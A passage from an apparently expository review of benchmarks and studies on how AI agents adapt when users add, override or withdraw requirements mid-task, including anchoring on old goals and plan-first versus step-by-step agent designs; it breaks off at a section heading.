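In the map task from the first section, the site had already computed a route from downtown Pittsburgh when the user asked for the trip to start at Randyland. In Zou and colleagues' account of the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the new starting point and still report the times for the downtown trip. Changing the "From" field would not have been enough, because the site would have shown the old times until it computed the route again.

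Zou and colleagues write that even capable agents "often continue with stale assumptions". They give the map case as an example but do not count how many failures stale assumptions caused, so "often" is their impression from reading the runs.

Zou and colleagues tested indirectly whether leftover work causes failures by moving the message to 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the way through the original run. If it does, a later interruption should do more damage, because the agent has more to undo. Between the earliest and latest positions, DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 30.3 to 24.2 percent, Sonnet 4.5 from 47.3 to 42.4 and Qwen3-235B from 31.5 to 27.9, while Opus 4.5 improved from 47.3 to 57.0. They conclude that large models reuse their earlier progress when the message comes late, but that this progress interferes with the work of smaller models.

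That conclusion is weakly supported. The published results for Haiku 4.5 at 40, 60 and 80 percent are identical to DeepSeek V3.1's on every site, and Mistral Large 3's result at 80 percent is a copy of Qwen3-235B's. Haiku's reported score of 27.9 percent at the 60 percent mark is about ten points below its scores in the main experiment, so the rows they share are probably DeepSeek's. For the four remaining models, the changes amount to 6 to 16 tasks out of 165, and one of the models that got worse is Sonnet 4.5, which is not a small model.

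### Several changes in one task

InterruptBench also has tasks with up to three messages, in which the user adds, corrects and withdraws details in a random order. Success rates rose with the number of messages. Opus 4.5 passed 5.5 percent of the tasks with no message, 21.2 percent with one, 36.4 percent with two and 41.8 percent with three.

This does not mean that interruptions help, because the opening request in these tasks is wrong or incomplete in three ways and every message supplies something the agent needs. After one message, the agent still lacks two of the three things it needs, so the design should produce a low score.

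Comparing the three-message tasks with the single-message ones is fairer, since both end with the same 165 goals. Opus 4.5 passed 41.8 percent of tasks after three messages and 51.5 to 55.2 percent after one. DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-235B also did worse with three. Sonnet 4.5 (41.2 percent) stayed within its single-message range, and Haiku 4.5 (38.8 percent) was slightly above its own. Repeated changes therefore seem to lower the pass rate a fair amount for some models and not at all for others, although the agent's early work is also further from the goal when the opening request has three faults instead of one.

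### Moving on to another task

Users sometimes switch from one task to another. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests this with customer-service agents for a bank, an airline and a shop. Another model plays the customer, with one of five personalities, and works through a list of goals that the agent cannot see. A bank customer might ask the agent to unlock a card and then to dispute a charge. The customer moves to the next goal after four turns on the same one, after a helpful step, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

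The benchmark has 315 tasks. The paper's larger figure of 2,835 "task sequences" is what three runs of every task with each of three models would come to. Rana and colleagues use four measures:

- Task success is a weighted average, $0.25C + 0.45A + 0.30B$, where $C$ is the share of required information the agent gave the customer, $A$ is its score for taking the right actions, and $B$ is the share of rules about its behaviour that it followed.
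- Tool-use efficiency is $0.6T + 0.4P$, where $T$ is the share of tool calls that ran successfully and $P$ is the share with valid inputs.
- Redundancy is the share of tool calls that repeat an identical call within three turns, or that exceed a limit of two calls to the same function.
- Recovery time is the number of turns after the change until the agent acknowledges the new goal, first calls a relevant tool, and achieves the goal. If the customer changes goal at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5.

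The paper's most prominent result is a recovery rate, which counts a change as "recovered" if the agent acknowledges the new goal and does not transfer the customer to a human, whether or not it completes that goal. On the newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 percent of changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2 percent, yet Claude had the higher task success (69.9 against 59.5 percent). Rana and colleagues also report a recovery rate of 48.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they say in their appendix that they lacked the credits to measure its recovery on those tasks.

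The paper's figures suggest that recovery rates were low because agents transferred customers to a human, though the paper attributes them to late detection, with Gemini often continuing its earlier plan for several turns. In banking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 58.5 percent of changes and transferred the customer after 40.1 percent. On the new retail tasks, Gemini recovered from 53.5 percent and transferred the customer after 45.1 percent. In every setting measured for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, recoveries and transfers together account for at least 96 percent of changes, so these three models rarely just missed the new goal. A transfer to a human can also be reasonable, as in the paper's sample run, where the customer asks about limits on wire transfers and GPT-4o has no tool that can look them up.

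Rana and colleagues describe a delay that looks like anchoring, in which the customer asks to do something else first but the agent keeps listing transactions for two more turns. They conclude that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered fastest of the three models. All three are now several generations old, and customers often announced the change.

Redundant calls made up 89.1 percent of GPT-4o's tool calls on the new retail tasks but only 13.5 percent on the new airline tasks. For Claude, the figures were 75.9 and 24.1 percent. Customers changed goals in both settings, so the difference must come largely from the kind of work. The limit of two calls per function accounts for 31 of GPT-4o's 89 percentage points in retail, and it could penalize an agent for looking up three different orders. Rana and colleagues give no redundancy rate for the same tasks with a fixed goal, so the redundant calls may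 have little to do with the change in goals.

### Revisions tied to the progress of the task

If every agent is interrupted after 60 percent of its actions, one may still be searching while another is comparing results. In DynaRev, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues instead send each revision when the agent reaches a milestone, a stage that any successful run has to pass through. For the flight task, the milestone could be seeing the results of a search for daytime flights. A model checks the page after each step and releases the user's message once the agent reaches the milestone. If the agent tries to finish early, it receives the next message anyway.

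Of the 181 tasks, 76 contain only additions, 62 include an override and 43 include a conditional override. The researchers made 107 of them from Online-Mind2Web, a collection of fairly short tasks on real websites, and 74 from Mind2Web 2, whose tasks require longer research across the web. The short tasks have about five requirements each and the long ones about ten. Agents may take up to 100 actions.

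| Model | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met (%) | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.698 | 43.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.735 | 42.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.604 | 39.2 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.681 | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.598 | 28.2 | 24.9 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed the most tasks, but this result may be biased because the same model built the tasks, decided when agents had reached the milestones and graded the results. It also completed only one more task than Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol took far fewer actions than the others, so it may have lost points by stopping too soon.

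Agents did not complete most tasks, even though they adjusted their next few actions after roughly two thirds of the revisions. In one failed run, the user allowed an alternative if a certain condition held. The agent correctly worked out that the condition held and identified a cheaper option that now qualified, but chose the more expensive one. This looks like anchoring on the original preference, though the run could have failed for other reasons.

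Agents also met requirements from the opening request more often than later ones. GPT-6.1 Sol met 63.1 percent of the opening requirements, 60.6 percent of those in the first revision, 50.0 percent in the second and 45.5 percent in the third. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 70.8, 67.1, 60.9 and 63.3 percent. Anchoring would produce such a decline, but so would the benchmark's design. Only some tasks have a third revision, and these tend to be the long, difficult ones. The grader also counts a requirement as unmet if the agent ran out of actions before the user could mention it.

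### Requirements that arrive in stages

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the changes themselves harm performance by comparing 30 of the tasks in which the user only added requirements with fresh runs under the same limit on actions. Across the five models, scores were higher with staged requirements in 32 percent of the 150 pairs, lower in 28 percent and the same in 40 percent.

Some models did consistently better or worse when the requirements came in stages. Qwen3.8 Flash did better on 11 tasks and worse on 3, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better on 5 and worse on 14. Claude's average score fell by 0.107 on the short tasks and 0.169 on the long ones. Most models also took more actions when the requirements were staged. After reading the runs, the researchers conclude that stages can lead an agent to the goal through manageable steps, but can also make it redo work, repeat the same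 steps on a page or run out of actions.

Coding agents benefited much more clearly. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced FeatureLoop, a set of 61 programming tasks in 34 existing software projects. They tested 12 models on it, all in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. Each task has two to eight stages, and a later stage never cancels an earlier requirement. In one task, the user of a drawing program first asks for a menu that creates and converts shapes, then for connecting arrows that bend to follow a shape when someone drags it, and then for blur effects. To complete the task, the agent has to satisfy every request and keep the program's original functions working.

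Agents completed 40.3 percent of the tasks when the first message contained all the requirements, 51.6 percent when the user made the requests in stages, and 64.1 percent when the user also reported errors. Every model did better with staged requests, with gains from about 5 percentage points for Hy4-Preview to 20 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, went from 59.0 to 68.9 percent.

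The 11-point average gain comes from extra work as well as the order of the requests, because each new request starts another complete round in which the agent can read, edit and test the code again. In DynaRev, by contrast, the staged and upfront runs have the same limit of 100 actions, which may be why web agents gained so little on average.

When the user only adds requirements, the main danger is that the agent stops meeting earlier ones. In FeatureLoop runs with error reports, Feng and colleagues rechecked requirements that had worked and found that 11.4 percent had stopped working. Even with these reports, only 15.4 percent of the stages that failed at first became fully correct within two repair attempts.

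Old code can also keep determining what the user gets, as the old route did in the map task. In one kind of failure, the agent writes and successfully tests a new routine for merging data, but the part of the program that users reach still runs the old code. Feng and colleagues found that in 75.3 percent of failed runs, the agent had either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a substitute for it.

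### Adding compared with overriding

FeatureLoop's gains are hard to compare with the many failures after overrides in web tasks, because the two results involve different kinds of work, different models and different opportunities to fix mistakes. The contrast might mean that agents can extend a goal but struggle to replace part of it. Testing that requires keeping the final goal the same and varying only how the user arrives at it.

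Pooled over the six models in InterruptBench, agents passed 36.0 percent of the tasks after an addition, 34.2 percent after a retraction and 33.6 percent after an override. Every model did worse after overrides than after additions, but the difference ranged from one task out of 165 for Qwen3-235B to seven for Mistral Large 3. Overrides therefore appear to be slightly harder than additions. This agrees with the small losses that Tack and colleagues found in most conversations where the user clearly corrected a detail.

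The comparison probably understates total anchoring, because additions can also leave outdated work behind, as the Randyland message did. The 2.4-point gap is at best an estimate of the extra harm when the user contradicts something in the request itself.

DynaRev's results by type are less consistent. The table gives the average share of requirements met.

| Model | Short tasks: additions | Short tasks: overrides | Short tasks: conditional overrides | Long tasks: additions | Long tasks: overrides | Long tasks: conditional overrides |
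|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.780 | 0.774 | 0.824 | 0.570 | 0.581 | 0.518 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.793 | 0.642 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.435 | 0.401 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.795 | 0.759 | 0.898 | 0.606 | 0.647 | 0.642 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.804 | 0.739 | 0.727 | 0.394 | 0.419 | 0.275 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.858 | 0.697 | 0.853 | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.516 |

On the short tasks, all five models did worse with overrides than with additions, Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.161. On the long tasks, all five did better with overrides. Four of the five models scored higher on conditional overrides than on plain overrides in the short tasks, although conditional overrides should be the hardest because the agent also has to check a condition. The groups contain different tasks with different final goals, and only 12 long tasks have conditional overrides, so differences in difficulty between the groups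 could easily outweigh any effect of the revision.

The score is also not very sensitive to anchoring. The short override tasks have 4.6 requirements on average, so an agent that follows the old value of one replaced requirement but gets everything else right still scores about 0.78. In the long tasks, which have about ten requirements, an agent that makes the same mistake scores 0.90. In a long task, an agent could ignore every override and lose less than it does from ordinary mistakes elsewhere.

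InterruptBench never gave agents the final goal at the start, and DynaRev did so only for additions, so neither benchmark has a baseline for overrides. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 46 percent of InterruptBench's override tasks, but these experiments cannot show how many of those it would have failed even if the user had given the final goal at the start.

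## What carries the old goal forward?

The experiments so far show how often agents fail after a revision, but not why the old requirement still influences them. To find out, researchers have to remove or change one part of what the model reads and keep the rest the same. The user's outdated words are one possible cause, since Chen and colleagues found that a superseded detail could lead to errors before the model had written anything. The agent's own replies, unfinished reasoning, actions and conclusions may also contribute. There is fairly good evidence that some of what the agent adds affects its later behavior, but most of that evidence comes from chat, maths problems and simulated rooms, and only one of the main experiments centres on a user who corrects the task.

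### The model's earlier replies

The simplest way to test whether a model's replies carry an old goal forward is to delete them. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this with 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each five to ten exchanges long. They had four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer every user message after the first from five versions of the history:

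- the full text
- the user's messages, with a placeholder instead of each reply
- the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary instead of each reply
- only the exchange just before the new message
- nothing except the new message

GPT-5 compared each answer with the one written from the full text for quality and staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its judgments and agreed with more than 90 percent.

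Three of the four models performed about as well with summaries, or with only the latest exchange, as with the full text. Only one did with placeholders, and none did with no history. Models needed so little history partly because 36.4 percent of the messages were new requests that made sense on their own. Other messages depended on the deleted text. For example, one user asked for references and later wrote, "The second one is not working", which a model can't act on without seeing the list it gave.

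Earlier replies can influence a model even when deleting them leaves the results nearly tied, because deletion removes both their mistakes and their useful work, and the two effects can cancel out. The replies in the main experiment also came from the chatbots in the original conversations, such as GPT-4, rather than the model being tested. When Huang and colleagues gave the models their own replies instead, two models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) answered better with the replies deleted.

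Maths problems have known answers, so they give a cleaner measure. Huang and colleagues took 103 of the problems that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces, and found that models recovered part of their lost accuracy when they could no longer see their earlier replies. In one problem, John cuts up a tree and sells the planks. The user first gave only the tree's height, 80 feet. Qwen3-4B assumed the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It used that volume to work out the usable wood, the number of logs, the number of planks and finally the income, $97.80. When it couldn't see its earlier replies, the model reached the correct answer, $96.

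The made-up diameter should have been harmless, because dividing the usable wood by the size of a log cancels it out. But the volume was slightly wrong (it should have been about 43.6), and the error carried through every later step. The user never asked for a volume, so there was no such instruction to retract.

In other conversations in the study, the user did revise the request. In one, GPT-5.2 had written code to plot data with a method called UMAP and had chosen the Jaccard distance measure. When the user asked for t-SNE instead, the model switched methods but kept the Jaccard setting, which Huang and colleagues count as a bug. In another, the user corrected the model's code for a charting library. GPT-5.2 agreed and fixed the function names, but kept the nonexistent package names from its previous reply. When it couldn't see its earlier replies, it left out both the Jaccard setting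 and the nonexistent package names.

To estimate how common such errors are, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 label 729 of GPT-5.2's replies. It labeled 104 of them (14.3 percent) as containing harmful material from earlier replies. The largest group, 39 replies or about 5 percent of the total, followed an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. However, many of the user's messages were not revisions, so they contained no change for the model to ignore.

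To test whether length alone caused these errors, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with random encyclopedia passages of the same length and generated new answers for 96 of the flagged cases. None of the new answers contained the error. This is weaker evidence against length as the cause than it seems, because the labelling model was searching for material carried over from earlier replies, and the encyclopedia passages contained little to carry over. The researchers also didn't generate a second set of answers from the original history, so we can't tell how many of the errors would have disappeared by chance.

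It is also hard to predict when a model needs its earlier replies. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to delete them. This kept more than 99 percent of the performance achieved with the full conversation while using 87 percent of the tokens, but it did not improve the answers.

### Unfinished reasoning

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a user may correct the problem while they are still reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* They changed a detail in maths and programming problems, let a model start on the altered version, then stopped it partway and inserted a correction that restored the original problem. The model then continued from its unfinished reasoning.

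In one programming problem, a jury scores each band from 0 to some maximum, and the correction changes the lowest score to 1. Any counting the model has already done with 0 as a possible score is now wrong.

Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the correction came late. Without the correction, models scored close to zero against the original answers, so they weren't simply recalling those answers from training. The main tests used three fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, because commercial providers do not let outsiders interrupt a model's reasoning.

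Wu and colleagues describe three types of failure, but only "self-doubt" results from a change to the problem. The model acknowledges the correction, expresses doubt about it and continues from the old version. In the jury example, it wrote that the user had given a new range, then returned to the range in the initial statement, even though it had been instructed to expect corrections. When the correction came 30 percent of the way through, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80 percent of the errors. GPT-5 labelled the errors, and the rate varied widely between models, with GPT-OSS showing very little self-doubt.

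The other two failures come from time pressure. In "reasoning leakage", the model has to stop thinking and answer, but it continues reasoning inside the answer, which can become ten times as long as usual. In "panic", the model is asked to hurry and abandons its reasoning almost at once. Panic lowered accuracy by up to 30 percent on hard problems. On easy problems, asking the model to hurry made little difference, so the interruption itself probably doesn't explain why accuracy on those problems fell after a correction.

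Wu and colleagues also tried following the correction with a few sentences written as if by the model, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user". This removed the loss on two sets of easier maths problems and reduced it on competition maths and programming. A paraphrase of these sentences worked about as well.

The old reasoning was still there in full, so on the easier problems it did harm mainly because the model had not accepted the correction. On the harder problems, some of the accuracy loss remained, and accuracy generally fell as the correction came later. This fits the idea that the old reasoning carries the old problem forward, since a later correction leaves more of that reasoning in the text. But a later correction also arrives when the model is closer to finishing, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

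Some of the doubt may come from the setup. The researchers inserted the correction into the middle of the model's own reasoning, where a user's words do not normally appear. When they sent it as a new user message instead, models did better than with the bare insertion, though slightly worse than with the added sentences. An agent may have less of this problem if its scaffold delivers corrections as ordinary messages or discards old reasoning between steps.

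### Actions that suggest the next one

An agent's record also contains actions, which often make one next step look obvious. If an agent has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, it will probably put the book on the shelf, even if the user now wants something else. Liu and colleagues studied how much the stated task keeps agents from continuing this way.

They first took 400 moments from recorded runs in a simulated household, a science laboratory and an online shop, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They kept the past actions and the current observation the same, and the model could ask a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3 percent of its responses in the household, 36.7 percent in the laboratory and 94.6 percent in the shop.

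The model acted more often when the record pointed to a specific next step. In the household, it acted in 99.7 percent of responses when there was such a step, compared with 28.9 percent when it still had to choose something, such as an object or a destination. In the laboratory, the figures were 60.2 and 1.8 percent. Liu and colleagues sorted existing situations into these groups rather than adding or removing the cue, so other differences between the situations may have contributed to the gap.

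In one shopping case, an earlier step had selected grey curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the prompt did not state the user's goal, but continued, "assuming 'grey' was the intended constraint (otherwise why click it?)", and bought them. The earlier click is some evidence of what the user wanted, but after a revision, the same inference leads an agent back to the requirement that the user has just replaced.

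The placeholder test shows that a record of past actions can be enough for a model to produce the next one when it has no goal to follow. To test whether models also follow the record when it conflicts with a stated goal, Liu and colleagues replaced the task in 458 cases, as in the cellphone example from the first section. Each new task made the next recorded action wrong, such as selecting blue when the user now wants red. They fine-tuned seven models on recorded runs and counted, at several points during training, how often the models took the wrong action anyway. The table gives the results for four of the models.

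| Model | Household: update 20 (%) | Household: update 800 (%) | Laboratory: update 20 (%) | Laboratory: update 800 (%) | Shop: update 20 (%) | Shop: update 800 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 18.9 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.1 | 42.9 | 1.8 | 16.3 | 3.4 | 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 55.0 | 8.6 | 33.1 | 1.9 | 22.9 |

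The share rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, all except the small Qwen3-4B in the shop. The old wording was gone, so the possible causes were the record, the current situation and any habits the model had learned.

The problem also depends on training. Models rarely repeated the old action early in fine-tuning, and even at the end most of them usually did something else. When a user actually revises a task, announcing the change might help the model notice it, but the old request would still be in the text.

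### Attention to the task description

Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may teach models to neglect the task. It rewards a model for predicting the recorded action, which the model can often do from the previous steps without checking what the user asked for. For example, if a recorded agent has chosen a size and a color, its next action is probably to buy the item. A model can learn this pattern without comparing either choice with the request.

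As evidence, the researchers measured attention, the weights a model gives earlier tokens when it produces a new one. They measured it on the same texts throughout training, so changes in what the models wrote could not affect the result. The average weight on each token of the task description fell overall, while the weight on the current observation rose.

This fits the explanation, but attention weights do not establish a cause. Later tokens can already contain information about the task, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a model may use the task without attending to its original wording. Average attention to that wording could also be low while a few parts of the model still attend to it closely. To show that falling attention causes the repeated actions, researchers would have to change the attention directly and see whether the actions changed.

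Liu and colleagues changed the training instead. Their method, Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL), adds a penalty when a model's predictions become less sensitive to the task. For each recorded response, they measure how badly the model predicts it under the true task, and how badly it predicts the same response under a similar but different task. Negative log-likelihood is the measure of bad prediction, with higher values meaning that the model found the response less likely. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the ratio is

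$$\rho = \frac{L_{\text{different task}}}{L_{\text{true task}}}$$

where each $L$ is the average negative log-likelihood per token. If the model takes account of the task, the response should be harder to predict under the wrong one, and $\rho$ should be above 1. If the model relies only on the rest of the text, $\rho$ will be close to 1.

The method compares this ratio with $\rho_0$, the ratio for the same example before fine-tuning, and adds to the usual training loss

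$$\lambda \max(0, \log \rho_0 - \log \rho)$$

averaged over the examples in the batch, with $\lambda$ set to 0.3. Suppose the ratio starts at 1.5 and falls to 1.2. The penalty for that example is then 0.3 × log(1.25), or about 0.07. If the ratio stays at 1.5 or rises, there is no penalty.

The table shows how often the models completed kinds of tasks that they had not seen in training, averaged over three training runs.

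| Model and environment | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With TPNLL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, household | 54.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, laboratory | 25.4 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, shop | 47.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of all three | 47.1 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of all three | 36.8 | 40.1 |

The gain for Qwen3-8B in the laboratory is large compared with the variation between runs, but the gains in the household and the shop are less certain. The benefit disappeared when the researchers picked the different task at random from the training tasks, possibly because the recorded response was already so unlikely under an unrelated task that the model learned little from the comparison.

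When Liu and colleagues replaced the task, Qwen3-8B also repeated the old action less often with TPNLL. This is better evidence of a cause than the attention measurements, because the researchers deliberately made the predictions depend more on the task. Attention to the task description also rose, but that may be a by-product. The gains in task completion in the table all come from tasks with a fixed goal, so they do not show that TPNLL helps when a user revises a request midway.

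### Conclusions that outlive their requirement

Deleting an outdated requirement may not be enough if the agent has already drawn conclusions from it. In the flight example, suppose the user asks for an overnight flight and the scaffold removes every mention of "daytime" from the text. The agent's notes recommending the 9:15, planning a hotel for 12 May and ruling out the late-flying airline would remain.

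The agent could now search for overnight flights, as the user asked, but still exclude the airline most likely to have one. It could then book a hotel for a night the user will spend on the plane. The new request doesn't obviously contradict the note "needs a hotel on the 12th", so to notice the problem, the agent would have to remember or work out why it had reached that conclusion. A written plan can preserve old assumptions in the same way. If the agent has already paid for the hotel, correcting the note will not cancel the booking.

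Zhang, Cao and colleagues argue that such conclusions keep influencing models, but they do not isolate this effect in an experiment. For their closest evidence, they gave Qwen3.5-122B the exact list of final requirements just before it answered, while keeping the whole dialogue in its context. Its average score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still below the 0.778 it scored when it received the final task in a single message.

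Uncertainty about the current requirements therefore explains only part of the loss. Something else in the dialogue also did harm. Plausible candidates are old conclusions, the superseded values that remained in the text, and any incomplete answers the model had already given.

A direct test would compare two edited versions of the same history, one with only the old requirement removed and one with everything that followed from it removed as well. If the agent did better with the second version, and the edit had not also removed useful work, the conclusions drawn from the requirement would be responsible for the difference. Existing studies each cover part of this test. When Huang and colleagues kept the user's old words but removed the model's interpretation of them, the flagged errors disappeared. When Liu and colleagues removed the old task but kept the actions taken under it, some models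 still repeated the old action. Both results suggest that the agent's own output can matter independently of the user's original wording.

### Changes applied in the wrong place

Some failures after a revision may have little to do with the old goal. The model may register the change but apply it badly, as in the IntentFlux function calls that had the new value in the wrong slot.

An old value left in a tool call can look like anchoring. Suppose the flight agent calls a search tool that has one field for the departure time and another for notes. After the user asks for an overnight flight, the agent writes "overnight" in the notes but leaves the departure time as "morning", so the search returns morning flights. A grader that looks only at the results would conclude that the agent had kept to the old request, when in fact it tried to follow the new one but didn't overwrite the old departure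 time. Reminding this agent of the user's goal might not help, since it already had the goal right.

In other cases, no old requirement survives. If the user asks for a stopover in Denver and the agent enters Denver as the destination, it replaces Boston, the destination the user still wanted. The agent has misunderstood what the new message changes, and it could make this mistake even if it ignored everything it had done before.

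Models in IntentFlux also often left withdrawn requirements out of their answers. This fits poor application of the revisions better than a persistent old goal, although Zhang, Cao and colleagues do not report how often either error occurred. Qwen3.5-122B usually filled in function-call slots correctly when nothing had changed, so the revisions probably caused its additional failures. It is unknown whether these failures came from old values or from uncertainty about where the new ones belonged.

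The model's earlier replies can also cause misapplied changes. In another of Huang and colleagues' maths problems, the user wanted to know how much tea there was at the start of a party. Ten quarts were left over, and four students had drunk 1.5 quarts each. GPT-5.2 correctly calculated 4 gallons. The user then added that 16 students had each drunk 2 quarts. The model left out the first four students and answered 10.5 gallons instead of 12. It answered correctly when its earlier replies were missing. The earlier answer apparently led the model to treat an addition as a correction and drop information that still applied, rather than to hold on to an old requirement.

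## Do agents that plan first adapt better or worse than agents that decide step by step?

It is unclear whether agents that plan first adapt to revised tasks better or worse than agents that decide step by step. A written plan can keep an agent pursuing an old goal, but the user can also read the plan and the scaffold can replace it. No published experiment appears to have settled the question by running both designs on the same revised tasks with the same model. The closest studies show some ways plans go wrong.

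### How the two designs work

Most agents that decide step by step are based on ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes a short thought, takes an action, reads the result, and repeats.

Plan-first agents take their name from work such as Plan-and-Solve, which Lei Wang and colleagues published in 2023. Plan-and-Solve was originally a prompt that asked a model to write a plan for a reasoning problem and then work through it, without tools. In the agent version that *GeoAgentBench* (2026) describes, the model writes a fixed sequence of steps for the entire task before it acts. Plan-and-Act, a 2025 system for web tasks, used one model to plan and another to execute, and the planner updated the plan after each of the executor's actions.

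*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) lists executors ranging from a simple program loop that calls a predefined function for each step, to a small model that picks the right tool for each step, to a full ReAct agent that receives one step as its goal. This matters when the user revises the task, because a ReAct agent can read the user's message and a program loop can't.

The two designs overlap in practice. A reactive agent may write "first I'll search, then compare prices" in one of its thoughts, which is a kind of plan. But its scaffold handles that sentence as ordinary text in the record, while a plan-first agent's scaffold stores the plan separately and uses it to determine what happens next.

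### The flight revision in each design

Suppose a plan-first agent receives the original request for a daytime flight from Los Angeles to Boston on 12 May for under $400, and its planner writes this plan:

1. Search for flights on 12 May and filter for morning departures.
2. Compare the morning departures under $400.
3. Fill in the booking form for the best one.
4. Find a hotel in Boston for the night of the 12th.
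5. Send the user the details.

A reactive agent given the same request has reached the same point without a plan. Both agents are filling in the form for the 9:15 flight when the user asks for an overnight flight instead.

| Part of the agent | Text it works from before the revision | Text it works from afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent's model | The request, its own thoughts and actions, and the results | The same text with the user's message at the end |
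| Planner | The request, from which it wrote the plan | Nothing new unless the scaffold calls it again |
| Executor | Step 3, the chosen flight and the booking page | The same, plus the user's message if the scaffold passes it on |

The reactive agent's model is certain to receive the message before its next action. It must then infer that the filter, the shortlist and the flight on the form are out of date. If it decided earlier that the user needs a hotel on the 12th, the record contains that decision, but nothing prompts the model to look for it. The record also strongly suggests pressing Continue on the form. Liu and colleagues found that some fine-tuned models followed such a record even after the researchers replaced the task.

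How well the plan-first agent adapts depends largely on which part receives the message. If only the executor does, it may abandon the 9:15, search again and fill in the form for an overnight flight. Step 3 is then complete, so the scaffold hands over step 4 of the original plan, and the agent looks for a hotel on a night the user will spend on the plane. If the executor is a program loop, it will continue with the 9:15 despite the message.

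The scaffold could call the planner again, but many scaffolds do so only when a step fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the third phase of the standard design as replanning "if execution fails", and Zhai and colleagues describe it in much the same way. Nothing fails in this example, because the form for the 9:15 accepts the passenger's name and the hotel site has rooms. A revision can make a step wrong without making it fail, so a scaffold that replans only after errors may run the old plan to the end. Zhai and colleagues say that research on plan repair in older kinds of AI has the same gap, because it mostly deals with a world that changes while the goal stays fixed.

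Plan-and-Act's planner can replan without a failure, so it avoids this problem as long as it receives the user's message. Its update can still be incomplete. It may change "morning" to "overnight" in steps 1 and 2 but leave step 4, the hotel step, unchanged because it mentions neither word. Some planners record which steps depend on which. Recording that the hotel depends on the flight would give the planner a reason to check the hotel after changing the flight, but it would not show that the hotel date was based on a daytime arrival.

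### Plans written after the user changes their mind

An agent can carry over a request the user has dropped even when it discards its plan and writes a new one from the whole conversation. Mitra, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested planners in this situation in *RECAP*. In one of their examples, a user asks for an Italian restaurant, the assistant asks whether they want pasta or pizza, and the user replies that they would rather have Mexican food. The planner's new plan was to identify an Italian restaurant, then search for pizza and pasta, and then look for Mexican restaurants.

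The planner had no old plan to copy here. It included the outdated requirement in a new plan because the requirement was still in the conversation, and it even treated the assistant's question about pasta and pizza as a user request. So an outdated step in an agent's revised plan doesn't necessarily come from the previous plan.

To see how common such problems are, Mitra and colleagues had language models write 810 conversations, checked them by hand, and sampled 150 for their main experiments. The planner was always GPT-4o with the same prompt. It received either the raw conversation, an ordinary summary, or a rewrite by a model that had instructions to find the user's latest intent. People then compared the resulting plans in pairs, looking at whether each plan reflected the latest intent, and also at made-up steps, missing steps, detail and order. These are the results for conversations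 in which the user changed their goal:

| What the planner received | Plan preferred (%) | Tie (%) | Other plan preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation | 21.4 | 59.5 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary summary | 2.4 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Rewrite focused on the latest intent | 50.0 | 45.2 | 4.8 |

Each row combines comparisons with both of the other versions, so the rewrite's 50 percent includes easy wins over the summary. The percentages are consistent with 42 comparisons per row. If each pair of versions was compared once on each of 21 conversations, the rewrite beat the raw conversation on seven or eight, lost on one or two, and tied on twelve. That would mean the planner usually produced an equally good plan from the raw conversation, although in about a third of cases the leftover material seems to have made the plan worse.

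The ordinary summary did badly because it often left out details of what the user wanted. Plan-first scaffolds that give the planner a condensed history to save space could have the same problem.

The rewriting model also made the opposite mistake, sometimes dropping requirements that still applied. This happened when it treated "fake intent shifts" as real changes. Mitra and colleagues use this term for cases in which the user seems to start a new request but is refining the old one. A scaffold that writes a new plan after every message could drop requirements in the same way.

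This experiment tested only the planning half of a plan-first agent. Nobody executed the plans, so an executor might have skipped the Italian restaurant, and the experiment didn't include a step-by-step agent for comparison. The graders also judged several qualities at once, so the table doesn't measure how often the plans kept the old goal.

### Whether the agent follows its plan

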